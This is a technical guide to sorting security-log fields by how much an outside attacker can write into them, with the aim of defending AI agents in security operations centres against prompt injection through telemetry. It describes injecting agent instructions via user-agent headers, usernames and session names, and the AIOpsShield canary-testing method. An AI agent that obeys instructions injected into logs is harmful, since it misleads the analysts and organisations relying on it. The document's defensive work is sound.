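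An attacker may also want to trigger a false alarm. The levels rank how hard a signal is to avoid, which may differ from how hard it is to produce. A rule that fires on a particular source address in X-Forwarded-For is easy both to evade and to set off on purpose. A level 5 signal may be much harder to avoid than to produce, since an attacker can create a harmless scheduled task just to waste an analyst's time. Precision doesn't measure how easily an attacker can stage a false alarm, because Feffer defines it against benign activity, not staged activity.

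The Perturb-ability Score grades how easily an attacker can alter the features that machine-learning network intrusion detectors rely on. These features are mostly numbers, such as packet counts and durations. A score of this kind can help decide which features a detector should depend on, but it doesn't do much to show whether a field can carry an instruction.

### Where current formats leave the mark

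*The Incident Detection Message Exchange Format version 2 (IDMEFv2)* (Lehmann, 2026), a March 2026 draft of the proposed replacement for IDMEF, drops IDMEF's "spoofed" attribute for sources and "decoy" attribute for targets. It gives each source an address, a hostname, a user, an email address and several other attributes, but none for whether any of them is forged.

The draft includes a confidence value between 0 and 1, but it applies to the detection as a whole. A detection of password guessing could have a confidence of 0.95 without any indication of whether the username or the address was genuine.

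The wording of the attributes makes this worse. The draft defines a source's user as the "User ID or login responsible for the incident". Software that followed this literally would identify m.okafor as responsible for the invented login. For the email attribute, the draft gives the From or Reply-To header of a phishing message as an example of a responsible address. Casey warned investigators in 2002 that the From header is easy to falsify.

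In the security section, Lehmann identifies no concerns that apply directly to the data format and concentrates on protecting messages from unauthorised access and alteration. Those protections are necessary, but a false username would still arrive intact. The document is a draft, due to expire on 28 September 2026, and later versions may differ, but Lehmann lists eight European research projects that have developed and used the format.

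A team could add the missing marks itself. The draft allows private attributes inside an attachment and has a notation for naming any field, such as Source.IP or Source.User, so an attachment could list those names with a text capacity and a truthfulness mark for each. But another organisation's software could not interpret the marks unless both sides had agreed on what they meant.

The other option is to keep the marks outside the schema, as MITRE does with its scores. Feffer's project maps fields from Windows Security events and from Sysmon, a Windows monitoring tool, to the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a shared schema for security telemetry from different products. The robustness and precision values are in the separate dictionary. Trust tiers can be stored the same way, and this works equally well with the Elastic Common Schema or OpenTelemetry's conventions because the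 schema doesn't need a place for the mark.

Such a table should have a row for each combination of schema field and log source. A single row for "source address" would assign the same tier whether a product records the connection's address or copies X-Forwarded-For.

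## Sorting the fields of common log sources

A field's tier depends on who supplies its value, but product documentation usually explains what the field is for and less often who supplies it. Microsoft's *4625(F): An account failed to log on*, the reference page for failed Windows logons, describes the workstation name as the name of the machine the attempt came from. Under one common logon protocol, the client software sends this name and can send a false one, although the description sounds as if Windows measured it.

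The tiers in the following tables assume an outsider without an account, except where the text gives the attacker more access.

### Web access logs

| Field | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| URI | Attacker-written | The server logs what the client asked for, even if no such page exists |
| Referrer | Attacker-written | The client reports which page it came from |
| User agent | Attacker-written | The client describes itself |
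| X-Forwarded-For, whole value | Attacker-written | The client can write the first part |
| Address that the company's own proxy added to X-Forwarded-For | Attacker-influenced | The proxy observed the connection |
| Status code | Attacker-influenced | The server sets it, but the client can provoke several codes |
| Time of the request | System-generated | It comes from the server's clock |

The referrer is a header in which a browser reports the page that contained the link, and nothing checks that the report is accurate. For years, spammers have sent requests with their own web addresses as the referrer so that the addresses appear in site owners' visitor statistics.

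Blocking a request doesn't keep its text out of the log. In an attack that SC Media reported from the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, the attacker put instructions for an AI agent in the user-agent field of a request, which Cloudflare's web firewall blocked and logged. URIs can also contain terminal control characters, and Splunk, which makes a widely used SIEM, publishes a search for them in the URI paths of its own web logs.

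X-Forwarded-For is harder to place because one value can have several authors. A proxy normally adds the address it received the request from to the end of whatever the header already contains. If the invented login passes through one company proxy, the web server receives this:

`10.20.0.15, 203.0.113.45`

The client wrote the first address and the proxy observed the second. A parser that takes the first address, on the reasonable assumption that the original client is listed first, will store the forged one.

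Taking the last address works only with a single proxy. Suppose that requests go through a content delivery network, which is an outside company's set of proxies, and then through the company's own load balancer. The delivery network adds 203.0.113.45, and the load balancer adds the address of the delivery network's machine:

`10.20.0.15, 203.0.113.45, 198.51.100.7`

The useful address is now second from the right. In general, if every request passes through n trusted proxies and each adds one address, the client's address is the nth from the right. Counting from the right also works when the part the client supplied contains extra commas or text that isn't an address.

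This rule fails if the outsider can connect to the load balancer directly. The load balancer would then add 203.0.113.45 to whatever he sent, and the second value from the right would be one he wrote. This address therefore belongs in the middle tier only while a firewall forces all traffic through the delivery network. If a network engineer relaxes that firewall rule, the field's tier changes even though the engineer hasn't changed the log.

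It is safest for the parser to store the observed address in its own field and keep the rest of the header as attacker-written text. A SIEM that stores the header in a single field has to treat all of it as attacker-written, as with the raw message.

### Windows logons

Windows writes event 4624 when a logon succeeds and event 4625 when one fails. Some fields need a tier for each event.

| Field | Failed logon (4625) | Successful logon (4624) | Reason |
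|---|---|---|---|
| Account name | Attacker-written | Attacker-influenced | A successful logon needs a name that matches an account |
| Security ID of that account | Often null | Attacker-influenced | Windows looks it up, so the attacker can only choose among accounts he can use |
| Workstation name | Attacker-written | Attacker-written | Under NTLM, the client supplies it |
| Source address | Attacker-influenced | Attacker-influenced | The attacker can connect from another machine |
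| Logon type | Attacker-influenced | Attacker-influenced | It depends on which service the client uses |
| Status and sub-status | Attacker-influenced | Not present | Windows picks the code, but the client can provoke several |
| Record ID and time | System-generated | System-generated | Windows assigns them |

NTLM and Kerberos are the two main protocols by which Windows machines check a user's identity over a network. The protocol used affects which client details appear in the logon record. According to Microsoft's *4624(S): An account was successfully logged on*, the Windows component that writes these events can only record what the authenticating service passes to it, so network logons with Kerberos probably lack a workstation name, and NTLM logons lack a network address. An answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site attributes the missing workstation name to Kerberos ticket requests,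 which have no field for it.

The second gap isn't universal, since the failed NTLM logon in LevelBlue's test had a source address and a port. This is weak evidence, because somebody probably chose the values for the demonstration. The port was 1337, the time was 13:37:00 and the workstation was called LEET. A team should check its own records before relying on either field.

If the address is missing, the workstation name may be all an investigator has to identify the source. Microsoft's *4776(S, F): The computer attempted to validate the credentials for an account* describes the event that Windows records when it checks NTLM credentials. For a domain account, the event appears on the domain controller, the server that holds the organisation's accounts, and identifies the source only by a computer name. The client supplies that name, so an investigator who traces an attack through this event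 alone is relying on unverified information about where it came from.

An attacker using NTLM could make a model report the workstation as PAYROLL without Neaves's injected instruction. His client could send that name, Windows would log it, and the model's summary would match the record.

A team should treat the workstation name as attacker-written until it has tested what its machines record. NetBIOS limits the name to 15 characters, which would put the field in the middle tier if the limit held in the logs. But NTLM sends the name as an ordinary string, and Neaves found that Windows logged usernames well beyond their documented length.

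The logon type is much safer. Microsoft lists nine types for failed logons, including type 2 for a logon at the computer itself, type 3 for one over the network and type 10 for Remote Desktop. Nine values amount to 3.2 bits, and an outsider can trigger only the few types that arrive over a network. An outsider can't make an attempt over the file-sharing service look like a logon at the keyboard. A program already running on the machine has more choice, because it can request a particular logon type from Windows.

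### How success or failure changes a tier

Microsoft's *Audit logon events* lists event 4625 as a logon failure with either an unknown username or a known username and a bad password. An unknown username can be any string, but the username in event 4624, which records a successful logon, has to match an account. In a company with 4,000 accounts, an attacker can therefore encode at most 12 bits in that field, and reaching that limit would require the password to every account.

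The field is named TargetUserName in both events, and a parser will typically map both to the same username field in the SIEM, so the outcome is easy to lose. A tier table that lists only the schema field and the log source would then give arbitrary typed text and a verified account name the same tier, so the table also needs to list the event number or the outcome.

The sub-status code of a failed logon can show whether the account name exists. Sub-status 0xC0000064 means that no account has the name, while 0xC000006A means that the password was wrong, which implies that the name matched an account. With 0xC000006A, an outsider could only have put existing names in the field, so it belongs in the middle tier even though the logon failed. The code 0xC000006D covers both cases, so a team that sees only this code should assume the name is arbitrary.

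The parser has to check both the status and the sub-status. In Microsoft's sample record, somebody tried to log on as Auditor. The status is 0xC0000234, which means the account is locked, and the sub-status is zero. Only an existing account can be locked, so the name is real, yet the security ID is null, as it was for Neaves's invented username. A null security ID therefore doesn't prove that the client made up the name.

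Requiring a username to match an existing account limits what an attacker can put in the field only if he didn't choose the account's name. On a website with open registration, he can register a sentence as his username and log in successfully with it. Windows domains have a smaller version of the problem. By default, an ordinary domain user can add up to ten computers to the domain and choose their names, and each computer gets an account that can log on.

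A successful logon doesn't make the fields it didn't check more trustworthy. For example, a Windows machine that accepts anonymous connections records them in event 4624 as successful logons under the name ANONYMOUS LOGON. An outsider doesn't choose that name, but his client can supply the workstation name, so he can get text into the event without an account.

The same reasoning applies to web requests, but it helps less. If the server returns status 200 (success), the path was probably one that the site serves, whereas a 404 can follow any path. Even in a successful request, the client can add almost anything after the question mark, because most websites ignore parameters they don't recognise. The URI therefore stays attacker-written whatever the status. A team that wanted a safer field could store the path separately and raise its tier only for successful requests, provided the site doesn't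 return 200 for pages that don't exist, as some do.

### Process creation in Sysmon

Sysmon records an event each time a program starts. It is now built into Windows, according to Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events*. An outsider normally can't influence which programs run, but a flaw in a web application may let him start one. The attacker in this table can already run programs on the machine as an ordinary user but is not an administrator.

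| Field | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | Attacker-written | Whoever starts the program chooses the arguments |
| Image, the full path of the program | Attacker-written | The attacker can name a file and save it in any folder open to him |
| Company, product, description and original filename | Attacker-written | Sysmon copies them from the program file |
| Hashes | Attacker-influenced | Sysmon computes them from a file the attacker can alter |
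| Parent image | Attacker-influenced | A program can name another running process as the parent, within its permissions |
| User | Attacker-influenced | The attacker can use only accounts he has access to |
| Process GUID | System-generated | Sysmon generates it |

An attacker can control the file name in an image path more easily than the folder. He can call his file almost anything, so *Process Creation*, a chapter of the security company TrustedSec's guide to Sysmon, warns against telling Sysmon to ignore programs by name alone. If Sysmon ignores everything called chrome.exe, it won't log malware with that name. The chapter's better rule also requires the program to be in Google's folder under Program Files, where ordinary users can't normally save files. An attacker with administrator rights can save files there, so the rule doesn't protect against him.

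That rule also requires the program to have a signature, but the chapter's list of fields for this event doesn't include a signature field, so a team should test the condition before copying it.

The company and original filename fields contain text that the developer put in the program's file, which Sysmon reports without checking. An attacker who writes his own program can give the company as Microsoft Corporation, or put a paragraph of instructions there. These fields have values only on Windows, and in the chapter's Linux example each contains just a hyphen.

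The original filename is still useful because many attackers use tools they didn't write. If someone copies powershell.exe and renames the copy report.exe, the image path changes but the original filename doesn't, so a mismatch between the two is worth investigating. But an attacker can edit the original filename stored in the file to match the new name, so a match proves very little. The edit does change the file's hash and invalidate any signature.

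An attacker can't practically write text into the hash. To make it begin with eight particular hexadecimal digits, he would have to try about 4.3 billion versions of the file on average, and the only letters he could use are a to f. The hash can still be misleading. If he runs a malicious script with the Python interpreter already installed on the machine, Sysmon correctly records the hash of the legitimate interpreter, and the command line may be the only field where the script appears.

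The command line can be false too. A program can start another one in a suspended state with harmless arguments, then replace them before the new process runs. Sysmon records the arguments when the process is created, so it logs the harmless ones.

The process GUID is a long identifier that Microsoft describes as unique to the process across a domain. Windows reuses ordinary process IDs, and the GUID avoids the resulting ambiguity. In the Linux example in *Process Creation*, part of the GUID encodes the second in which the process started. That part is 60df-6178. Swapping the halves gives the hexadecimal number 617860df, which is the number of seconds from the start of 1970 to 20:11:11 UTC on 26 October 2021. An attacker who chooses when to run a program therefore chooses some of the digits. The field still counts as system-generated, for the same reason that a timestamp does.

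### DNS and DHCP

A DNS log records the names that machines look up. A DHCP log records which device received which network address, and when. DHCP requests come from devices on the local network, so the attacker in the DHCP rows is a visitor who has joined the office Wi-Fi.

| Field | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DNS query name | Attacker-influenced | The protocol limits its length, but it has room for a long sentence |
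| DNS query type | Attacker-influenced | The client picks it from a list of codes |
| DNS answer containing text | Attacker-written | Whoever runs the domain writes the answer |
| DHCP client hostname | Attacker-influenced | The device names itself, in at most 255 bytes |
| DHCP hardware address | Attacker-influenced | Software on the device can change it, but it has only 48 bits |
| Start of the lease | System-generated | It comes from the DHCP server's clock |

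An outsider can get a name of their choice into a company's DNS log without contacting its DNS server. They can send the company an email whose sender address uses a long name under a domain they own. If the company's mail server performs SPF checks, it will look up that name, and the DNS log will record the name with the mail server as the client. The client address is correct, but an analyst could wrongly conclude that malware on the mail server was contacting the domain.

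A defender can learn less from a successful lookup than from a successful logon. An attacker who owns a domain can set it to answer for every name under it, so he can put any sentence that fits into the name and the lookup will succeed. The need for a successful lookup limits what he can write only when someone else controls the domain. For example, names under example.com resolve only if the company has created them or set up a catch-all answer.

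DNS answers deserve more suspicion than queries because a TXT record can hold free text, including spaces and punctuation. Some network sensors log the answer next to the query, so a team that has classified only the query name will miss the field where an attacker has more room to write a readable instruction.

The DHCP hostname can hold about as much text as a DNS name, but its main danger is that investigators use it to identify machines. When an alert contains only an internal address, an analyst often checks the DHCP log to see which device had it at the time. If a visitor named their laptop PAYROLL, the analyst will find that name. The hardware address next to it is a better lead because the analyst can compare it with the company's inventory, although the visitor could copy the real payroll machine's hardware address too if they knew it.

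### Email

| Field | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Attacker-written | The sender writes it |
| Display name | Attacker-written | The sender writes it, and it need not match the address |
| Attachment filename | Attacker-written | The sender chooses it |
| Received headers from before the company's server | Attacker-written | The sender can invent them |
| Received header that the company's server adds, whole value | Attacker-written | It repeats the name the sending machine gave |
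| Connecting address in that header | Attacker-influenced | The company's server observes it |
| Time and message ID in that header | System-generated | The company's server produces them |

The display name is the text that mail programs show in front of the address, or in place of it on a small screen, so a message from any address can appear to come from "IT Helpdesk". Pandey and Bhujang name email headers among the text that attackers choose, but none of the six fields they used for injections was a header. Their success rates therefore don't measure how well an injection in a subject line works.

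Every mail server that handles a message adds a Received header at the top, so the headers list the message's route in reverse. Any Received headers below the one added by the company's border server arrived with the message. Some may be accurate, but a sender can invent others to suggest that the message started at a bank. The internet's mail standard forbids servers to change or delete existing Received headers, so the border server can't remove forged ones as it does forged Authentication-Results headers. The forged Received headers stay in the message for an analyst or a model to read.

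Even the company's own header isn't entirely the company's work. This one is invented:

`from payroll.example.com (unknown [192.0.2.61]) by mx.example.com with ESMTP id 7F3A2; Mon, 5 Oct 2026 09:20:41 +0000`

The sending machine gave its name as payroll.example.com, and the company's server copied that name into the line. The server then recorded the address it saw, 192.0.2.61, and wrote "unknown" because it could not confirm a reverse DNS name. The rest of the line also comes from the server, so a parser that takes the word after "from" as the source picks the only part that the outsider supplied.

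A parser that identifies the right header by the text "by mx.example.com" can also pick the wrong one, because a sender can put that text in a forged header. Position is more reliable. The parser should read down from the top, through the headers that the company's own servers added, and stop at the first one whose connecting address is outside the company. As with X-Forwarded-For, this depends on knowing the route that mail takes, and a new filtering service in front of the border server would change the correct stopping place.

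### AWS CloudTrail

CloudTrail is Amazon Web Services' log of requests to its cloud services. An outsider can write little in it. He can try to sign in to the management console or request files from storage that the company has made public, but CloudTrail records requests for individual files only if the company switches that on. The table assumes an attacker with more access, who has stolen one user's credentials.

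| Field | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| userAgent | Attacker-written | The client describes itself |
| requestParameters, whole value | Attacker-written | The client supplies the details of its request |
| userIdentity | Attacker-influenced | AWS checks the credentials, but part of the value may be a name the caller chose |
| sourceIPAddress | Attacker-influenced | The attacker can connect from another machine |
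| errorCode | Attacker-influenced | AWS sets it, but the client can provoke several codes |
| eventID | System-generated | CloudTrail assigns it |
| eventTime | System-generated | It comes from AWS's clock |

A false userAgent can be more convincing here than in a web log. When an AWS service makes a request on a customer's behalf, the field often contains that service's name, such as cloudformation.amazonaws.com. An attacker can send the same text from his own computer, and his request will look like routine automation to anyone who reads only that field. When a request really comes from a service, the service's name usually also appears in sourceIPAddress, which the attacker can't write to.

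The contents of the requestParameters field depend on the request. For a new virtual machine, they may include a machine size, which has to come from AWS's list, and labels, which can hold free text. The field as a whole belongs in the tier of whichever value attackers can control most, but a team that needs the machine size can classify that value separately.

File names are among the log fields that attackers can control most freely. Manivannan and Alharthi point out that whoever writes or requests a stored file chooses the name that appears in the log. An attacker without permission to save files can therefore request one that doesn't exist, and CloudTrail can record the requested name along with the error.

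The userIdentity field is the most likely to end up in too high a tier, because AWS has authenticated the caller. In AWS, a user or program can temporarily take on a role, which is a set of permissions. Whoever takes on the role normally chooses a name for the session, and CloudTrail shows that name at the end of the caller's identity. The name can have up to 64 characters, drawn from letters, digits and seven symbols, so it can hold about 390 bits, or 60 characters of plain text. An attacker could enter a short instruction or a colleague's name. The company can prevent this with a rule for the role that accepts only certain session names.

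Unlike Windows, CloudTrail doesn't record the typed username when a console sign-in fails because the user doesn't exist. It substitutes a fixed phrase saying that the name was hidden for security reasons. This keeps passwords out of the log when people type them in the username box by mistake. As a side effect, it also prevents attackers from injecting instructions through this field. However, investigators can't see which names an attacker guessed, which could reveal, for example, that the attacker was working from an old staff directory.

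### The DEF CON 34 catalogue

These tables show what an attacker can send and what a sensor will record, but they can't show how much of it remains after a SIEM parses, shortens and renames the fields. Pandey and Bhujang don't settle this either. They generated their logs with a program, put each injection in one randomly chosen field, and reported success by type of attack, defence and task but not by field. They warn that truncation and other changes in real logs could make injections either more or less successful.

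In *Poisoning the SOC*, John Seymour of Salesforce catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM. He then tested whether text injected into each field reached the AI agents built on top of the SIEM and changed what they did. He presented the work as a poster at DEF CON 34 on 7 August 2026, according to the schedule of AI Village, which hosted it.

The abstract doesn't name the surviving fields, the SIEM or the agents, and gives no success rates. It supports only the claim that some attacker-controlled fields survive in at least one real system, which is too general to check any row in the tables against. AI Village adds poster files to its archive as authors submit them, so the catalogue may still appear there.

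Even the full catalogue would describe only one company's pipeline. Another company might use the same SIEM but cut user agents to 100 characters, or drop the referrer to save storage, so its logs would contain a different set of fields.

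## Testing which fields an attacker can reach, and grading derived fields

A team can build its own version of Seymour's catalogue by sending a canary string, a unique harmless marker, through an input and then searching its stored telemetry for it. Any field that contains the marker can hold text from outside.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues automated this test in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2026), as the setup phase of AIOpsShield, a defence for AIOps agents. These are language-model agents that read telemetry to diagnose faults in IT systems and recommend or carry out repairs. Pasquini and colleagues tested only IT operations, but they expect attacks on these agents to work in SOCs too, because both kinds of system feed logs to a model in much the same way.

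### Sending the marker

The setup phase starts by listing the application's endpoints, which are the addresses where it accepts input, such as a login form. A crawler records the requests a browser makes while somebody uses the site and keeps those that carry input. The defender can add any endpoints the crawler missed.

A fuzzer, a program that sends many altered requests, then puts the marker into the form fields, URL parameters, cookies and headers of the recorded requests. It also adds parameters whose name is the marker, and requests pages that don't exist. Both additions are worth copying. Some applications log an unknown parameter as a new field, so the client controls the field's name as well as its value, and a search of values alone would miss a marker in the name. Requests for missing pages help because applications tend to log failures with the input that caused them.

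In SocialNet, an imitation social network used as one of the test applications, a request for a missing page produced an error entry with the client's text in the file path, the request line and the referrer. The path looked server-generated because it began with /usr/local, but the client had supplied the last part.

Once the fuzzer has finished, AIOpsShield searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker, both in any capitalisation and in base64. Base64 encodes three characters at a time, so the marker's encoded form depends on its position in the text. `CANARY` on its own becomes `Q0FOQVJZ`, but `u=CANARY` becomes `dT1DQU5BUlk=`, which doesn't contain the first string. It is safer to decode base64 values before searching them.

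The setup phase uses the same marker for every input, so a match shows that outside text can reach a field but not which input carried it. A team can also identify the input by giving each one its own marker with a serial number at the end. Markers made of letters and digits work best because URL encoding leaves them unchanged.

The team can then send two more values to the fields that the marker reached. One contains spaces and punctuation, to show which characters survive. The other is long and has numbered sections, to show where the SIEM cuts it off. Together, the results give an estimate of each field's text capacity. Neaves did something similar when he lengthened his usernames to 120 characters.

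AIOpsShield's fuzzer sends only web requests, but the method works for other log sources. A tester can put markers in the username of a failed Windows logon, the subject of an email, the hostname of a laptop that joins the office Wi-Fi, or the name of a harmless program. The tester should then search for the markers in the SIEM's alerts as well as its events. Many alert rules fire only after several events, so the tester may have to repeat an input until the rule fires.

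### From a match to a template

The next entry of the same kind will have a different time and username, so AIOpsShield derives a template from each entry where it finds the marker. The template separates the entry's fixed wording from the parts that vary.

One SocialNet entry resulted from a request to unfollow a user who didn't exist. It starts with a timestamp and a warning level, and ends like this:

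`TException - service has thrown: ServiceException(errorCode=SE_THRIFT_HANDLER_ERROR, message=User: CANARY is not registered)`

AIOpsShield gives the entry to a language model, which writes a regular expression, a pattern that software can use to recognise text and extract parts of it. The model also labels each part. In this entry it labelled four:

| Label | Value | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | 2025-Jun-01 08:51:02.149987 | Trusted |
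| exception_type | ServiceException | Trusted |
| error_code | SE_THRIFT_HANDLER_ERROR | Trusted |
| username | CANARY | Untrusted |

The username is untrusted because it held the marker, and AIOpsShield treats everything else as trusted. This part of the pattern extracts the username:

`message=User: (?P<username>[^\n]+?) is not registered\)$`

The expression `[^\n]+?` matches one or more characters other than a line break. The dollar sign requires the entry to end after the closing bracket, so the expression matches everything up to the last occurrence of "is not registered)". Without the dollar sign, a client could cut the match short by including those words in the username.

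If the entry is already structured, as metrics and traces usually are, AIOpsShield derives a schema itself and uses the model only to assign the labels.

The marker's six capital letters are a poor sample of what an attacker might send, so AIOpsShield makes five versions of the entry before the model writes the pattern. Each version replaces the marker with a different random string of printable characters. The pattern has to match all five versions, and the extracted values have to include the inserted string. If either check fails, the model gets an error message and tries again.

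Pasquini and colleagues ran the setup phase on three applications. It produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for a hotel booking system called HotelReservation, and 132 for an online shop called AstronomyShop. Each template represents one form of telemetry entry, so these are not counts of fields or weaknesses. HotelReservation probably has so few because an outsider could get text into its telemetry only through the URLs recorded in traces.

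AstronomyShop has the most templates, but most requests to it left none of the injected text in its telemetry. In the attack experiments, which used the same fuzzer, AstronomyShop produced fewer than 6 entries containing that text per 100 requests, compared with about 22 for HotelReservation and 75 for SocialNet. A test with only a few dozen requests could have wrongly suggested that attackers can reach almost none of AstronomyShop's fields.

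### What a missing marker means

A marker in a field proves that outside text can reach it, but a missing marker is weaker evidence that it can't, because the test may never have changed the right input. AIOpsShield's fuzzer changes only the headers that the browser sent during the recording, and browsers don't normally send X-Forwarded-For. The header that caused the trouble in the invented login would go untested unless somebody added it. In structured input such as JSON, the fuzzer changes only the top-level values, so it misses anything nested.

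Some inputs also take a long time to reach a log. For example, an application might log a visitor's display name only when an administrator deletes the account months later. Even a thorough test covers only one attacker position, so a crawler that isn't logged in won't find inputs open only to account holders.

The marker may also arrive in a form that the search doesn't recognise, such as a hash. The tester can compute the common hashes of the marker and search for those too. A parser that accepts only valid addresses will reject `CANARY`, so the marker won't appear in the source address column even if an attacker can write 10.20.0.15 there. The tester needs a marker that suits the field's type, such as an address from a block reserved for documentation, or an unusual number for a numeric field.

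Most attacker-influenced fields can't hold a marker at all. In the SocialNet entry, AIOpsShield treats the error code as trusted, although the client provoked the error by naming a user who didn't exist. Elsewhere in the paper, Pasquini and colleagues do distinguish text the attacker fully controls from values such as IP addresses, which the attacker can influence within limits. Their setup phase has only two labels, which is enough to stop injected text. But a team that copied "trusted" into its tier table as "system-generated" would put many fields in the wrong tier.

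A comparison test can find attacker-influenced fields. The tester first sends the same request several times and notes which fields change, such as the event ID and the timestamp. The tester then changes one thing, such as the machine that sends the request or whether the page exists. Any further fields that change are at least attacker-influenced. The test also finds most hashes. It can't classify the fields that change every time, so the tester has to check the documentation for those.

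The templates can fail too. Pasquini and colleagues call the generation of patterns a heuristic, say they can't guarantee that the patterns are correct for every input, and recommend checking them by hand. Three weaknesses deserve attention during that check:

- The pattern above rejects line breaks. If the application logged a username containing one without escaping it, the entry would not match.
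- The five random strings replace the marker in an entry that the application has already logged. They don't reveal how the application would have escaped or shortened those strings. The timestamp and error code are also the same in all five versions, so the checks say little about whether the pattern can handle other values there.
- A random string will practically never contain the entry's own fixed wording. Another SocialNet entry has the username, then "is not registered", then the client's address. A pattern that stopped at the first occurrence of those words could mistake part of a cleverly chosen username for the address.

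At run time, AIOpsShield cleans only entries that match a template, so unmatched entries reach the model unchanged. Applying the tiering procedure's default of distrust would instead mean treating every unmatched entry as attacker-written.

### Code, documentation and reruns

Reading the parser's code can reveal branches that no test request triggered, such as a rule that prefers X-Forwarded-For when the header is present. It also shows where the parser shortens, hashes or validates a value. Vendor documentation covers events that are hard to provoke safely, and for a closed product it may be the only account of where a value comes from.

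However, documentation describes what the vendor intended, and reading the code of one component doesn't show what the rest of the chain does. Anyone relying on the 20-character limit that Neaves had read about would have approved the Windows username field, but a test with 21 characters would have exposed the mistake. An engineer can also understand a parser perfectly and not know that a proxy rewrites the header before it reaches the parser.

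A team that finds a marker in a field should therefore lower the field's tier at once, whatever the documentation implies, but a clean test alone shouldn't raise a tier. Before classifying a field as system-generated, the team should have both a clean test and code or documentation that explains how the field gets its value.

The results go out of date when anything between the client and the stored record changes. A new application release may reword an error message so that the old template no longer matches. Updating a parser, moving a proxy, switching on debug logging or adding an alert rule can give an attacker a new route to a field. Each of these changes is a reason to repeat the affected part of the test.

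Some changes happen without the team's knowledge, especially in cloud services. The team can catch many of them by sending a small set of markers on a schedule and comparing the fields they reach with the previous list. A sudden rise in entries that match no template is another sign of such a change.

Scheduled markers can go through the live system, but it's better to derive new templates on a separate copy of the application. Pasquini and colleagues argue that attackers can't manipulate the setup phase because the telemetry contains no text from outside users at that stage. On a live system, an entry with the marker might also contain a real visitor's text, which would then reach the language model that writes the patterns.

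### Rules for derived fields

Marker tests find derived fields that copy text, but usually miss counts, hashes and lookups. A team can work out the tier of a derived field from its inputs and from what the software does with them:

- **Copying, joining or shortening.** The result takes the tier of the least trusted input. Reversible encodings such as base64 count as copying.
- **Counting, hashing or testing whether something is true.** The result has practically no room for text, but the attacker can still influence it. If any input is attacker-written or attacker-influenced, the result is attacker-influenced.
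- **Looking something up.** The result takes the tier of whoever controls the record that the lookup returns. If the attacker can affect which record that is, the result can't rank above attacker-influenced.

A field derived only from system-generated values, such as the weekday of the sensor timestamp, stays system-generated.

The measure of text capacity explains the second rule. If software computes a field y from an input x by a fixed procedure, and y can take M different values, then

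$$C(y) \le \min\big(C(x),\ \log_2 M\big)$$

An attacker therefore controls at most 1 bit of a true-or-false field, however long the input was. If he can produce any number of failed logins from 0 to 1,000, he controls about 10 bits of the count. A hash may have 256 bits, but he has no practical way to make it spell a sentence. A lookup also takes the record as input, so the bound holds only if the attacker can't write the record.

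Even a one-bit derived field can do harm. Suppose the SIEM uses X-Forwarded-For to add a field to the invented login showing whether the request came from inside the company. The field will be true because the header contains 10.20.0.15, even though the request came from outside.

Some fields that look like counts also contain copied text. A table of failed logins per username pairs each number with text entered by a client. A "most common user agent" field copies a user agent string. A parser that reduces user agents to browser names removes that text if it chooses from a fixed list, but some parsers pass along unrecognised text.

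Applied to an outsider without an account, the rules give these results:

| Derived field | How software produces it | Tier | Room for a sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of failed logins | Counting | Attacker-influenced | No |
| Inside the company, yes or no | Testing X-Forwarded-For | Attacker-influenced | No |
| Alert title containing an attempted username | Joining | Attacker-written | Yes |
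| Reverse DNS name | Lookup, in a record that whoever rents the machine can often set | Attacker-written | Yes |
| Organisation in a domain's WHOIS record | Lookup, in a record filled in by the registrant | Attacker-written | Yes |
| Country of the source address | Lookup, in a vendor's database | Attacker-influenced | No |
| Raw message | Joining | Attacker-written | Yes |
| Model's summary | Unknown processing of the whole prompt | Attacker-written | Yes |

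### Alert titles

Some SIEMs can build an alert's title from event values, even though the title looks like the SIEM's own wording. *Common rule settings*, part of the manual for Elastic's SIEM, describes a "rule name override" that shows the value of a chosen event field as the rule's name in the alerts table. The manual suggests using the category that Suricata, a network intrusion detector, gives an event. This is fairly safe if Suricata takes the category from its own rules.

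Elastic's rule *External Alerts* (2020) covers events that other security products have marked as alerts, and uses each event's original message as the title of the resulting alert. Whether an attacker can write in the title depends on what the other product puts in its messages. Since the rule accepts alerts from many products, a team should treat these titles as attacker-written until it has checked the products it uses.

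Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, can also insert event values into titles. One Microsoft template for failed logins includes `{{AccountName}} failed to sign in to computer {{ComputerName}}`. For the invented login, a similar template would produce a title beginning "m.okafor failed to sign in", presenting the unproven name as fact.

Sentinel limits a title to 256 bytes and three event values. The fixed words in Microsoft's example title take up about 45 bytes, which leaves room for the 120-character username that Neaves got Windows to record.

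According to Microsoft, when a query produces more than 50 customised values, Sentinel drops them all and the alerts revert to the default. An attacker who tried more than 50 usernames might therefore also be able to remove the usernames from all the titles, including the genuine ones. Clarkson and Schneider would call this suppression, because correct information is lost.

Rules can also fill other alert properties from event values, and these properties differ in how much data they can hold. Severity has four permitted values in Sentinel, so it holds 2 bits. An attack technique must be the letter T followed by four digits, which gives about 13 bits. Remediation steps are free text. A Microsoft blog post describes copying them from one alert into another, which is reasonable if the product that raised the first alert wrote them itself. If they came from a field that an attacker can write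 to, the attacker's text would appear where analysts expect advice.

Titles can also pass from one product to another. Elastic's rule *Microsoft Sentinel External Alerts* (2025) uses the display name of a Sentinel alert as the title of a new Elastic alert, and another Elastic rule takes its title from an earlier Elastic alert. Text that a client submitted as a username could therefore pass from Windows to Sentinel to Elastic, then into a ticket or a chat message. The text would still be attacker-written, but the name of the final field would not indicate this.

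The tier table should list the inputs of every derived field, so that their tiers can be tracked. *Update an Analytic Rule's Custom Details*, a guide from the Western Australian government's SOC, notes that event values copied into Sentinel alerts can also group incidents and feed automation, so losing track of a tier can affect more than an alert's wording.

### Lookups

Hosting companies often let customers choose the reverse DNS names of the machines they rent, so an outsider can set the name to vpn.example.com. The name therefore counts as attacker-written under the lookup rule. That is a stricter grade than in the login record, where the name was in the middle tier because DNS names have a length limit.

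A SIEM can verify the name by checking whether it resolves to the source address. The false VPN name would fail, because the outsider can't change example.com's records. He could still pass with a long name under a domain he owns, so the check makes the field more accurate but doesn't reduce how much text he can put in it. He could also change the name afterwards, so the SIEM should store the answer it received when the event arrived.

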